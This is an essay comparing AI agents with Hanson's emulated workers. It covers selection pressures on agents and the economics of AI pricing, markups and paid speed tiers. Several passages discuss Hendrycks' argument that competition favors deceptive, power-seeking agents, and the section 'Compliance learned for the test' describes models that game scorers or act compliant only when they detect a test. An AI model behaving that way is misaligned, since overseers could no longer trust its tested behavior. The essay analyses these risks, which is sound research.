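AI agents can differ in their training recipe, data, weights and standing instructions. Copying the weights passes on a variant exactly, while new base models inherit from earlier ones more loosely. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, notes that developers reuse successful architectures, datasets and training environments even when they train a model from scratch. He compares this to web browsers, where Chrome won users from Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Microsoft's current browser, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

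At least three groups of people choose among AI agents, and they see different evidence.

| Who chooses | Among what | On what evidence | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training runs and versions of a model | Test scores, cost, trial use | Weights, data and training methods |
| Business customer | Models and standing instructions | Price, finished work, complaints | The chosen model and the instructions that worked |
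| User | Products, and sometimes rival answers | Whether an answer seemed good | The product, and any ratings that feed later training |

Many developers and customers also consult benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored test tasks. If they all rely on the same benchmark, their separate choices together select much more strongly for whatever it measures.

In Hanson's account, emulated workers help decide whether they are copied, so a willingness to make copies for low pay spreads. This trait has no direct counterpart in AI agents, among which dispositions spread if they lead people to run more instances.

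Selection may well favor compliance, but developers, sellers and buyers don't all want agents to comply with the same person. A shop may want a sales agent that follows its instructions even when a product doesn't suit the buyer. The buyer would prefer an agent that admits the product is unsuitable, and the developer may want one that refuses some requests from both. Selection could therefore make agents more obedient to whoever pays for them without making them safer for anyone else.

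### Docile or selfish

Caplan expects selection to produce docile workers, while Hendrycks starts from the same Darwinian logic and expects the most influential AI agents to be selfish. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some must spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, and Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between countries will then favor agents that deceive, seek power and have weak moral constraints.

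One of his examples compares a company that tells its agent never to break the law with a rival that only tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when that is profitable and safe. It will therefore tend to do better, and other companies will copy it. Both agents could be perfectly obedient to their owners, so this example is compatible with Caplan's prediction.

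The definition of selfishness accounts for more of the disagreement. Hendrycks applies the word to behavior that spreads an AI's own information at the expense of humans, whether or not the AI intends it. By this definition, an agent that takes over someone's job is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build smarter systems that are harder to interpret. An entirely docile agent could do either on request.

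The two still disagree about agents that act against their owners. Hendrycks illustrates natural selection with male lions, which often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mothers are then readier to mate again. No one bred lions to do this, whereas farmers choose which cattle to breed and can remove the dangerous ones. Both animals meet Lewontin's conditions, so we can't tell from those conditions whether AI agents will become more like lions or cattle. That depends on whether people keep choosing which agents to copy and can recognize the ones they want to remove.

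Hendrycks expects people to give up much of this control. In his scenario, companies check an agent's work carefully at first, then drop the checks after months or years without a correction. Later they let AI systems design their successors, and a great many AI generations could pass within one human generation. This expected loss of control is the weaker part of his argument because the three conditions do not imply it. It depends on how companies and governments behave, and he concedes that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition that drives natural selection.

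### Selecting a mind and training one

An employer of emulations has to find compliant people, while an AI developer can try to make a model compliant. In the Price equation, this difference appears in the second term, which is zero for exact copies. Suppose the developer picks the best of 1,000 variants, as in the earlier example, then trains it further before copying it. If the training raises compliance by five standard deviations, the total change is about six standard deviations, only one of which comes from selection.

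Training can go this far because its effects accumulate. If each of 1,000 training steps moves a trait by a hundredth of a human standard deviation in the same direction, the total shift is ten standard deviations. On a bell curve, fewer than one person in 10^23 lies that far out, and only about 10^11 people have ever lived, so no search among humans could find such a person. Real training does not move traits so evenly, and human units may not suit every trait of a model, but the developer isn't limited to minds that already exist. Hanson's ems can go beyond the range of existing human minds only through a limited set of tweaks.

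Caplan's objection applies more strongly to AI agents than to ems. For ems, Hanson could answer that the most productive humans need breaks, friends and wandering thoughts, and that an employer who wants their skills must accept those needs too. But an AI developer doesn't start with a whole person. If an agent works better without some human trait, the developer can try to train the trait away, and productivity studies of human workers are weak evidence of whether this would harm the agent's work.

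Selecting people and training models also have different side effects. An employer who copies a talented lawyer gets her temperament as well. The correlation of 0.3 in the example is invented, but psychologists can measure how such traits go together in people. AI variants may have no stable correlation to measure, since the next training run can change it. Narrow training can also alter behavior that seems unrelated, as it did in the model trained to write insecure code. A developer can therefore move a model's traits much further than an employer could by choosing among people, but knows less about what else will change.

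### Compliance learned for the test

Training also involves some selection, since it makes the kinds of answers that score well more probable. Scores depend on behavior, so they affect motives only through what the model does.

One variant of an agent may learn to do what its user needs, while another learns to do whatever earns a high score. As long as the scoring is accurate, they behave the same way and score equally well. The covariance between this difference in motive and the number of copies is then zero, so selection favors neither variant. If scorers sometimes mistake a convincing answer for a correct one, the second variant scores higher and spreads. Hendrycks similarly lists both being useful and merely appearing useful among the traits that could help an AI spread. More tests of the same kind don't solve this problem, because the second variant does better wherever the scorers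 make mistakes.

An emulation could deceive its employer too, but the employer would know more about it. The person it was scanned from had lived for decades, mostly in situations that had no bearing on whether she would be copied. Former colleagues could describe how she behaved when nobody was checking her work. Psychologists also know a good deal about how honesty in one part of a person's life relates to honesty in another. A new AI variant has no comparable past, so nearly everything known about its behavior comes from training, testing and earlier versions that may differ from it.

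This advantage would shrink over time. Hanson expects later scans to be of young people, who can learn more easily. Parents and investors who hoped to found a successful clan could prepare a child for selection from an early age, so the child's behavior in those years would be weaker evidence of how they behave when nothing is at stake.

Hanson's ems also agree to be tested occasionally in simulations that they can't distinguish from reality while inside. Any unusual opportunity to betray an employer might be one of these tests, so ems are especially loyal in unusual situations. Such tests could also discipline an AI agent that cared about the consequences of failing, but only if it couldn't tell the tests from real work. According to the International AI Safety Report, some models can already tell the difference. Such a model could comply during a test and behave differently afterwards.

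Unlike an employer of humans, developers can restore a model to the same starting point, change one detail of a situation and run it again thousands of times. An employer could do the same with an emulation, but not with the human candidates for scanning. Repetition helps reveal a model that behaves differently when it detects a test, provided that some of the situations are realistic enough for the model to mistake them for ordinary work.

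## Price records on whether AI work sells near the cost of compute

Customers choose among AI agents partly on price, and most sellers post their prices. Agents earn no wage, so the closest test of Hanson's prediction about pay is to compare what clients pay for an agent's work with what the compute costs. In an archived email, *Re: No AI for Nano/No Nano for copyloads*, Hanson (2000) agreed that copying should push the cost of labor down to roughly the cost of hardware and energy, but only "once there is enough competitive entry". Falling prices alone cannot confirm the prediction, because a price can fall quickly and still be many times the cost of compute.

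### What a seller pays for

A company that sells a model's output pays for accelerators, electricity, training, staff and sales. Its marginal cost is the cost of serving one more request. This excludes training, which the developer pays for before serving any customers.

Whether the cost of another request includes chip rent depends on how busy the chips are. If a seller has rented chips for the year and some stand idle, another request costs little more than the electricity. Nvidia's H100 draws about 0.7 kilowatts. If cooling and the rest of the server use as much again, electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour costs about 14 cents an hour, compared with the list rent of $3.99 that IntuitionLabs found. When every chip is busy, the seller must rent another one or turn other work away, so the cost includes rent too.

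Over a longer period, the seller also pays for idle hours, because it needs spare chips for busy times. A chip that rents for $3.99 an hour and is in use half the time costs $7.98 per hour of use. Hanson's prediction is about this longer-run cost, since nobody would keep renting out chips at a price that covered only the electricity.

Sellers charge more for output tokens than for input tokens because a model generates output one token at a time but can read a prompt in a single pass (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, 2025). Cached input tokens, which the seller has already processed and stored, are the cheapest. An agent rereads its growing context at every step, so most of the tokens it uses are cached. In the coding tasks in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), 90 to 94 percent of tokens were cached input. Output was less than 4 percent of the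 tokens but at least half of the bill.

### Prices for a fixed level of capability

The price of reaching a given test score has fallen very quickly. Epoch AI measured the fall in price per token using leading models' results on six benchmarks over three years. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. Across all the scores Epoch tracked, the annual factor ranged from 9 to 900. The fastest falls were the most recent, so Epoch was less sure that they would last.

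A price per token can mislead if newer models use more tokens. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, use many more. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark. They then fitted the equation

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

where t is time in years, and the logit stretches the scale so that gains near a perfect score count for more. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in the log of the price for the same score. A value of −2, for example, would mean that the price falls by a factor of e², or about 7.4, each year.

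Among the models that offered the best scores for their price between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. High scores became cheaper much faster than low ones. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year in the top group of scores and only 1.7 in the bottom group. But the cost of running frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were larger and reasoned at greater length. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. A client who always wants the best agent may therefore pay more each year, even as the previous year's quality becomes much cheaper.

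Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a far slower decline. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores, and compared two kinds of price index. A matched-model index follows each model's own price, while a hedonic index estimates the price of a fixed quality. If one model costs $10 per million tokens all year and a much better one enters at the same price, the matched-model index doesn't change but the hedonic index falls. From January 2025 to July 2026, Zhu's matched-model index fell by about 7 percent a year and the hedonic index by about 40 percent.

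The whole decline in the hedonic index came from better models. The average list price rose by about 7 percent a year, while average capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations over the 18 months. Half of the decline occurred in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026.

| Series | What it follows | Period | Factor by which the price falls each year |
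|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | Each model's own price per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07 |
| Zhu, hedonic index | Price per token at constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 (1.4 to 2.4 with other methods) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 |
| Emberson and Roodman, cited by Zhu | Cheapest way to reach a given level on tasks | Since 2023 | About 13 |
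| Epoch AI | Price per token of reaching a given score | Three years | 9 to 900 |

The series differ partly because they track different models. Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, while the steeper series track the cheapest models that reach a given score. A buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears benefits from the steeper decline. But the choice of models can't fully explain the gap, because when Zhu tracked only the cheapest listing above a fixed level of capability, the price fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.3 a year.

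The periods also differ, since Zhu's begins after some of the early price cuts. Another possible cause is that a small, cheap model can do well on one benchmark without matching a larger model on the many that make up Zhu's scale. Six of the scale's ten main benchmarks showed signs that models may have seen the questions in training. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but it slowed the decline in every version of the index, because the index also depends on how far apart the models are on the scale.

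The price of a completed task is less certain than the price of a token. Zhu has withdrawn a per-task result from an earlier version of the study, and none of the current per-task estimates can distinguish a rise from a fall. For these estimates, Zhu applied token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 to all the earlier months. The per-task estimates also include only 14 of the 87 models behind Emberson and Roodman's estimate, so they can't test that estimate. The price of a task could fall more slowly than the price of a token if models use more tokens per task, or faster if they use fewer.

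None of these series measures the gap between price and cost. Gundlach and his colleagues tried to isolate it by comparing closed models with open-weight ones. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they estimate that better algorithms cut prices by a factor of about 3 a year, a larger effect than they attribute to hardware or shrinking profit margins. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the estimate as 3.22, with a 90 percent interval from 1.54 to 6.75. Because the calculation assumes that hosts of open-weight models charge little more than the cost of their chips, it can't be used as evidence that they do.

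### Many hosts for one model

Open-weight models come closest to the free entry that Hanson assumed, because a company needs chips and software to host one but doesn't have to train it. Demirer and his colleagues studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to many models through one account, and checked many of their findings against data from Microsoft's Azure cloud. During 2025, the number of hosts grew from 27 to 90, and more than 20 of them offered some of the same models.

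Open-weight models cost about 90 percent less per token than closed models with similar benchmark results. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report the same gap in a 2026 journal version of the study. This fits Hanson's condition, which implies low prices where many sellers can offer the same worker and high prices where one company controls it.

Even so, competition among hosts seems far from perfect. If customers saw all hosts of a model as interchangeable, a host that cut its price by 1 percent would take nearly all the business. Demirer and his colleagues estimate that its sales rise by only a little more than 1 percent. In the standard formula for a seller that maximizes profit, the price depends on this responsiveness, or elasticity, e:

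price = marginal cost · e/(e − 1)

The price would be 1.25 times marginal cost with an elasticity of 5, and 11 times marginal cost with an elasticity of 1.1. Hosts probably charge far less than 11 times marginal cost, because the estimate relies on day-to-day price changes and customers may take longer to switch. The economists also acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate the effect of price on demand from the effect of demand on price. Still, the low estimate suggests that customers care about other differences between hosts, such as reliability and speed.

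The price gap between open and closed models is also a poor measure of the markup on closed ones. Open-weight models accounted for less than 30 percent of tokens on OpenRouter despite their lower prices, so many customers evidently saw differences that the benchmarks did not show. Closed models may also need more compute. Gundlach and his colleagues found that in November 2025, most of the best-value models at low and middle prices on GPQA Diamond were open-weight, while most of the top-scoring models were closed.

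Hanson's prediction should therefore be most accurate for work that doesn't need the best model. On OpenRouter, customers mostly used models well below the frontier for translation and role-play, but chose models close to it for programming. Many hosts can offer the models that compete with translators, but the model that competes most closely with programmers may still have only one seller.

### What Anthropic earns above its serving costs

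Anthropic's accounts, published on October 26, 2026, in the prospectus for its sale of shares, allow a more direct comparison of price and cost. The operating losses below come from The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), and the other figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The third row is calculated by division. Half-year accounts in a US prospectus are normally unaudited.

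| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Cost of serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of serving cost | $1.14 | $6.84 |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Operating loss | $2.14 billion | $0.69 billion |

Tom's Hardware calculates that the share of Anthropic's revenue left after serving costs rose from 12 percent in the first half of 2025 to 85 percent a year later. Anthropic therefore went from charging slightly more than it cost to serve its customers to charging nearly seven times that cost. After also subtracting marketing and the fees of companies that resell Claude, the share rose from 2 to 66 percent. Open-weight models were about 90 percent cheaper than closed ones in 2025, but that gap can be a misleading measure of markup, because markup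 could explain very little of such a gap for Anthropic, at least in the first half of the year.

OpenAI has filed confidentially for its own share sale and postponed the sale to next year, so there is no public prospectus that outsiders could use to make the same comparison.

Despite its high markup, Anthropic made an operating loss over the half-year. Its spending on all compute, including training, research and free use, was 3.8 times its spending on serving paying customers, so it would have needed to charge 3.8 times the serving cost to cover compute alone. It also had to pay for staff, sales and everything else. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that the company made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter.

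This fits Hanson's comparison between trained uploads and software. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and each task costs $1 of compute. If customers buy a billion tasks, the developer breaks even at $2 a task. If they buy only 100 million, it has to charge $11. Competition between developers can push the price towards these levels, but the price can't stay at $1 for long, because no developer would pay for training if it expected to sell at $1. The comparison with Anthropic isn't exact, since much of its research spending goes towards future models rather than the ones customers are using.

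The price can fall to $1 once other companies can host the weights without paying for the training. But the developer can't recover its $1 billion by selling the model's output at that price. Better models will keep coming down to prices near the cost of compute only if someone has another reason to train them and give away their weights, such as selling related services.

### Scarce chips and scarce power

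Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Training costs can't explain why its markup grew so much so quickly. According to Tom's Hardware, the company attributes part of the change to buying compute 12 to 18 months before it needs it. It also reports that demand has consistently exceeded what its compute could supply. A seller in that position has little reason to cut prices, since it couldn't serve the extra customers.

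The shortage also makes serving costs harder to interpret. Suppose Anthropic pays $2 an hour for a chip under an old contract, while the same chip would now rent for $4. Its accounts record a cost of $2, but each hour spent serving customers uses chip time worth $4. If all its compute were like this, prices at 6.8 times the recorded cost would be only about 3.4 times the current cost of compute. The rest of the markup would come from having secured chips before they became more expensive.

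Rents give some idea of how large such gains can be. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* page from November 2026, AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand still exceeds supply. Renting an H100 around the clock at $3.99 an hour would cost about $35,000 a year. Hanson's $10,000 computer had to earn about $4,000 a year. At the same ratio, a $30,000 chip would need to earn $12,000 a year, or $1.37 an hour if it were always busy. The other $2.62 has to cover the rest of the server, the building, electricity and idle time. Whatever remains is the owner's profit from the shortage, but a single list price can't show how much that is.

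A shortage of power affects chip rents mainly by limiting how many chips can run. Electricity for an H100 costs 14 cents an hour, so doubling the electricity price would add only 14 cents an hour to the cost of running it. But if new data centers can't get a connection to the grid, their chips can't add to the supply, and rents may rise until enough customers drop out. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in April 2026 that five large technology companies own over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. Those companies would therefore collect much of any rent increase caused by the shortage, except from customers who had fixed their prices in advance.

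New computing capacity will show how much of Anthropic's markup depends on scarcity. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once all the hardware is delivered. Anthropic's annualized revenue in the second quarter was about $46 billion. The company warns that its margins may shrink as the hardware arrives. If margins hold up even when chips are plentiful, a likelier explanation than scarcity is that customers don't regard competing models as equally good.

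So far, Anthropic has passed some efficiency gains on to customers without giving up its markup. In September 2026, it reported that its Opus 5.5 model cost about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5, thanks to lower prices and greater efficiency, "while preserving our margins". Such a cut lowers the maximum wage that a human competing with the model can earn, even if the seller's margin stays the same.

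### The cost of one repair

Suppose an agent repairs a software bug using 10 million tokens, and its seller charges $3 per million for new input, $0.30 for cached input and $15 for output. These prices are invented, but they have the same proportions as the list prices of the model Kimi K3, as implied by the bills in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* With that study's mix of tokens at low effort, the buyer pays about $10 for the repair. If the seller spends 15 cents on serving for every dollar of revenue, as Anthropic did in early 2026, the compute costs the seller about $1.50. An engineer who took two hours at $75 an hour would cost her employer $150.

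| One software repair | Cost |
|---|---|
| Compute | $1.50 |
| Tokens at list price | $10 |
| Engineer | $150 |

Many price comparisons, including Zhu's, would overstate the second figure because they combine the posted rates by assuming three input tokens for every output token. At the prices above, that gives $6 per million tokens, or $60 for the repair. The actual bill is a sixth of that because most of an agent's tokens are cached.

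List prices also leave out discounts for large customers and for work that can wait. Zhu found that one model had three different prices on the day of its release, depending on where customers bought it. The prices businesses pay have fallen faster than list prices if discounts have grown, and more slowly if discounts have shrunk.

A cheap attempt may also fail. On one of the study's tasks, the agent succeeded only 47 percent of the time when it worked at low effort from the original description of the bug, compared with 99 percent at higher effort. At 47 percent, an employer needs a little over two attempts on average for each success, which costs about $21 in tokens. If the engineer spends 15 minutes checking each attempt, her time adds about $40, bringing the total to $61. Comparisons with human costs can leave out the cost of failed attempts if they count only the tasks that agents complete.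 Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, warns that agents may succeed more often on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make them look less expensive than they are across a normal workload.

If the seller charged only for compute, the total would fall from $61 to about $43, nearly all of it for the engineer's time. So as long as agents' work needs this much checking, the employer pays far more than the cost of compute, even when tokens sell at cost.

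## Price records on the cost of running faster

An employer pays an engineer the same whether she is waiting for an agent or checking its work, so a faster agent may be worth a higher price. Hanson expects a fast emulation to cost no more per thought than a slow one over an enormous range of speeds, but sellers of language models charge two to six times the standard price per token for faster service.

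### Why speed is cheap for an emulation

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be proportional to its speed, for speeds between about a millionth of human speed and about a million times human speed. An em 1,000 times faster than a human, which he calls a kilo-em, would cost 1,000 times as much per hour as a human-speed em but do 1,000 times as much thinking, so each thought would cost the same. The matching prediction for a language model is that a token costs the same however fast the model produces it.

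A brain has a huge number of slow parts working in parallel, so an emulation has a lot of room to run faster. According to *Scales*, a chapter of the book, a neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest electronic circuits switch about 10 billion times faster. If computing one firing of a neuron took 10,000 circuit cycles, an em could run a million times faster than a brain. Hanson's "top cheap" speed is the highest speed at which an em's cost is still nearly proportional to its speed, and expensive energy or cooling would lower it. An em still needs memory to hold its state however slowly it runs. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* puts Hanson's middle estimate of the slowest worthwhile speed at a ten-billionth of human speed.

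If speed carries no premium, ems can choose their speed for other reasons. *Variations*, another chapter, puts the most common speed within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed. Slower ems would see their jobs change before their careers ended, while faster ones would notice signal delays when they met colleagues across a city. Ems who often talk to each other also benefit from thinking at similar speeds, so Hanson expects speeds to clump, with each common speed about eight times the next slower one. Managers and programmers would run fast because a fast em can coordinate more tasks. Faster ems would also have higher status, and the clumps would form a class system.

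### One decoding step

Because a language model produces its output one token at a time, the chip has to bring the weights from memory to its arithmetic units again for every token. This takes much longer than the arithmetic for a single request, so providers process many users' requests together in a batch. The chip reads the weights once per step, uses them for every request in the batch and gives each request one new token. The requests share the cost of the step:

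cost per token = (hardware rent per second × step time) / batch size

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the step time for the simplest case, in which one chip serves requests with short contexts:

step time = max(p · N/B, 2 · N · b/C)

N is the number of weights, p is the number of bytes per weight, B is the number of bytes the chip reads per second, b is the batch size and C is the number of arithmetic operations the chip performs per second. The first term is the time spent reading the weights and the second is the time spent on arithmetic. The chip does both at once, so the slower one determines the step time.

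Suppose a model has 20 billion weights of two bytes each, or 40 gigabytes. An H100 takes about 12 milliseconds to read them. It can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so the arithmetic for one token takes 0.04 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for 300 simultaneous requests takes as long as reading the weights once. At a rent of $3.60 an hour, the chip costs a tenth of a cent per second. A million tokens then cost $12 if the chip serves one request at a time and 4 cents if it serves 300 at once. Each request gets about 83 tokens a second in both cases.

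Beyond 300 requests at once, each request slows down but the cost per token stays the same. An hour of a slower agent's output therefore costs proportionally less, as Hanson expects for ems. This makes 83 tokens a second the setup's "top cheap speed", Hanson's term for the fastest speed at which cost still rises only in proportion to speed. An em would reach that limit at a million times human speed, but an ordinary language model service may already be there.

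A provider can generate tokens faster by spreading the model's weights over several chips, so that each chip has less to read. The chips must then exchange partial results many times per token. Each exchange has a minimum delay and takes longer with larger batches because there is more data to send. High speed therefore requires more chips and smaller batches, both of which raise the cost per token. The table below assumes, for illustration, that the exchanges between eight chips take 0.5 milliseconds per step plus 0.02 milliseconds per request.

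| Chips | Batch size | Step time | Tokens per second for each request | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 12 ms | 83 | $0.04 |
| 1 | 30 | 12 ms | 83 | $0.40 |
| 8 | 300 | 8 ms | 125 | $0.21 |
| 8 | 25 | 2.5 ms | 400 | $0.80 |

Between the first row and the last, speed rises by a factor of 4.8 and the cost per token by a factor of 20.

Spending more can't increase speed indefinitely on these chips, because the delays grow as more chips take part. Erdil calculates that Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion weights, can produce at most 234 tokens a second for one user, on about 26 H100s. If the chips could exchange any amount of data without extra delay, the fastest setup would cost only about three times as much per token as the cheapest. Erdil calls this result unrealistic, because providers have to shrink their batches to limit the data the chips exchange.

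Larger models also have lower top speeds. For models that use all their weights for every token, Erdil finds that the minimum time per token grows roughly with the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times larger takes about twice as long. In 2024, the fastest host using Nvidia chips served Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens a second, at least half the calculated maximum.

Different hardware can raise the limit. Cerebras makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer and puts memory on the chip, where the arithmetic units can read it much faster. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs its GPT-5.6 Sol model on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens a second, or up to 14 times the standard speed.

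### What providers charge for speed

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed several prices for GPT-6.2 Astra. The fast mode speed below comes from OpenAI's *Fast mode*, and the 24-hour limit for batch jobs comes from eesel AI's *GPT-6 Astra pricing*. OpenAI gave the Ultrafast figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, so GPT-6.2 Astra may speed up by more or less. The last column assumes that the agent produces tokens without pausing, at the highest claimed speed.

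| Service for GPT-6.2 Astra | Price per million output tokens | Price relative to standard | Claimed speed relative to standard | Hourly bill relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch, up to 24 hours | $20 | 0.5 | None stated | – |
| Within 8 hours | $24 | 0.6 | None stated | – |
| Within 2 hours | $28 | 0.7 | None stated | – |
| Standard | $40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fast | $80 | 2 | Up to 2.5 | 5 |
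| Ultrafast, to February 2027 | $120 | 3 | Up to 14 | 42 |
| Ultrafast, from March 2027 | $240 | 6 | Up to 14 | 84 |

If prices followed Hanson's rule for ems, a token would cost the same at every speed. An agent in fast mode, which runs at 2.5 times standard speed, would then cost 2.5 times as much per hour as a standard one. It actually costs 5 times as much because the price per token doubles, an increase of 67 percent for each added multiple of standard speed. Ultrafast is much faster but adds less per multiple, 15 percent until March and 38 percent afterwards, possibly because specialized chips have a higher speed limit.

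The cheaper services make customers wait longer for results, but a batch job can still run at full speed once OpenAI has chips free. The discount probably reflects the value of using chips when demand is low, as with cheap electricity at night, so it doesn't show that a slower model costs less per token.

The premium for speed can also change without any sign that the cost of providing it has changed. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*, Anthropic first charged up to six times the standard price to run Opus 4.6 at 2.5 times the speed. Mercer's *Claude Opus 4.8 pricing* reports that Anthropic charged only twice the standard price for this later model, and Anthropic's *Fast mode* still lists the speed as up to 2.5 times standard. OpenAI's Ultrafast price is already scheduled to double.

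Markups on the standard service make the cost of speed even harder to infer. Suppose serving costs 15 cents per dollar of revenue at standard speed, as it did on average for Anthropic in early 2026. Opus 4.8's output tokens, which sell for $25 per million, would then cost $3.75 per million to serve. In fast mode they sell for $50 per million, which would cover the cost even if each token used 13 times as much chip time. Fast mode could also be priced higher only because customers in a hurry will pay more.

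Sellers ration speed as well as charge for it. If a large customer's traffic grows by more than about 50 percent in 15 minutes, OpenAI may move some of that customer's requests back to standard speed and charge standard prices for them. When a seller limits faster service this way, its posted price may be lower than what buyers would have paid.

Not all buyers get the advertised speed. Dividing 750 tokens a second by 14 suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol's standard speed is about 54 tokens a second, which would make fast mode about 134 at best. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* guaranteed large businesses only 80 tokens a second. At that speed, they would pay double for about 1.5 times the standard speed.

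### Faster agents or more of them

An employer in a hurry can also divide the work among several agents. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, gives the gain from speeding up part of a job. If a part that takes a fraction f of the total time becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − f) + f/s)

For parallel agents, f is the share of the job that can be divided and s is the number of agents. For faster tokens, f is the share of time the agent spends producing tokens and s is the increase in speed.

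Suppose a programming job takes one agent 100 minutes. It spends 60 minutes producing text that several agents could have written at the same time, 20 minutes on reasoning in which each step depends on the last, and 20 minutes waiting for tests. With OpenAI's relative prices, including the full Ultrafast price, the choices are:

| Arrangement | Minutes | Token bill relative to one standard agent |
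|---|---|---|
| One agent, standard | 100 | 1 |
| Four agents, standard | 55 | 1 |
| One agent, fast | 52 | 2 |
| Four agents, fast | 34 | 2 |
| One agent, Ultrafast | 26 | 6 |

Four standard agents finish almost as soon as one fast agent, for half the price. In practice they would cost somewhat more than the table shows, because each must read some of the same background and one has to combine the results. Adding more standard agents can't bring the job below 40 minutes. Generating tokens faster can also shorten the 20 minutes of reasoning, but not the tests.

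If speed carried no premium, an employer of ems would choose one em at four times the speed over four at the original speed, because the single em would cost no more and would need no coordination. The premium on speed for AI agents gives their employers a stronger reason to use parallel copies than employers of ems would have.

Sellers' advice follows the same logic. Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and rapid changes to code, and standard mode for long autonomous tasks. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* advises against fast mode for large data-processing jobs that nobody is waiting for. The advice is more credible because both companies are steering customers away from a more expensive service, although they may also want to save scarce capacity. Cerebras, which gains from demand for speed, likewise suggests Ultrafast for a few difficult problems and standard processing for routine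 tasks that can run in parallel.

OpenAI says that when one of its systems fails, its engineers use Ultrafast to read logs, identify the next checks and prepare a repair. Speed helps because each check depends on the last result and every minute of the outage matters. But the engineers still decide what to deploy, and faster tokens don't speed up their judgment. OpenAI's researchers also expect to run several rounds of experiments in a workday instead of one overnight, which will work only for short experiments.

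Agents have other delays that faster tokens barely affect. Anthropic notes that fast mode mainly speeds up token output and does less to shorten the wait for the first token. An agent that makes 100 short tool calls waits for a first token 100 times. A better model may save more time by working more efficiently. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports about 40 minutes per task for GPT-6 Astra and 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These times come from a simulation of delays, so they may differ in real offices.

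Agents, like Hanson's slowest ems, also cost money to keep in memory while they do almost nothing. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to keep an agent's processed context ready for reuse for 30 minutes, and $20 to keep it for 12 hours. If an agent waits all afternoon for a manager's approval, its operator must either pay the higher rate or process the context again.

### Speed classes among AI agents

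Providers sell a few distinct speeds instead of a continuous range, and OpenAI calls Ultrafast "a new speed class". OpenAI lists speeds of up to 2.5 times and up to 14 times standard, a ratio of 5.6. Two speeds are too few to test Hanson's ratio of eight. Ems would match their speeds to make conversation easier, whereas OpenAI's distinct speeds come from the hardware setups that providers choose to sell. Agents that exchange written messages have little need to match speeds, since a message can wait until its recipient is ready.

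Membership in these classes isn't very permanent either, since a customer can choose a different speed for each request, much as Hanson's ems could change speed by moving to other hardware. But Anthropic charges for switching partway through a conversation, because its fast and standard modes store processed context separately. Switching to fast mode with 500,000 tokens of context costs $4 on Opus 5.5.

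The fastest AI agents still seem far slower than a typical em. Someone who speaks 150 words a minute produces about 3 tokens a second. By this measure, 54 tokens a second is about 16 times human speed and 750 is about 225 times, just below the bottom of Hanson's range for the most common em speed. The comparison is very rough because people leave many of their thoughts unspoken, while models often write out their reasoning at length.

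High speed has not been a sign of an elite language model. Until Ultrafast, customers who wanted immediate answers usually had to choose a smaller or more specialized model. In July 2026, OpenAI guaranteed more tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Luna than for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Luna's output cost a twenty-fifth as much. Ultrafast is closer to Hanson's picture because it sells high speed on an expensive model.

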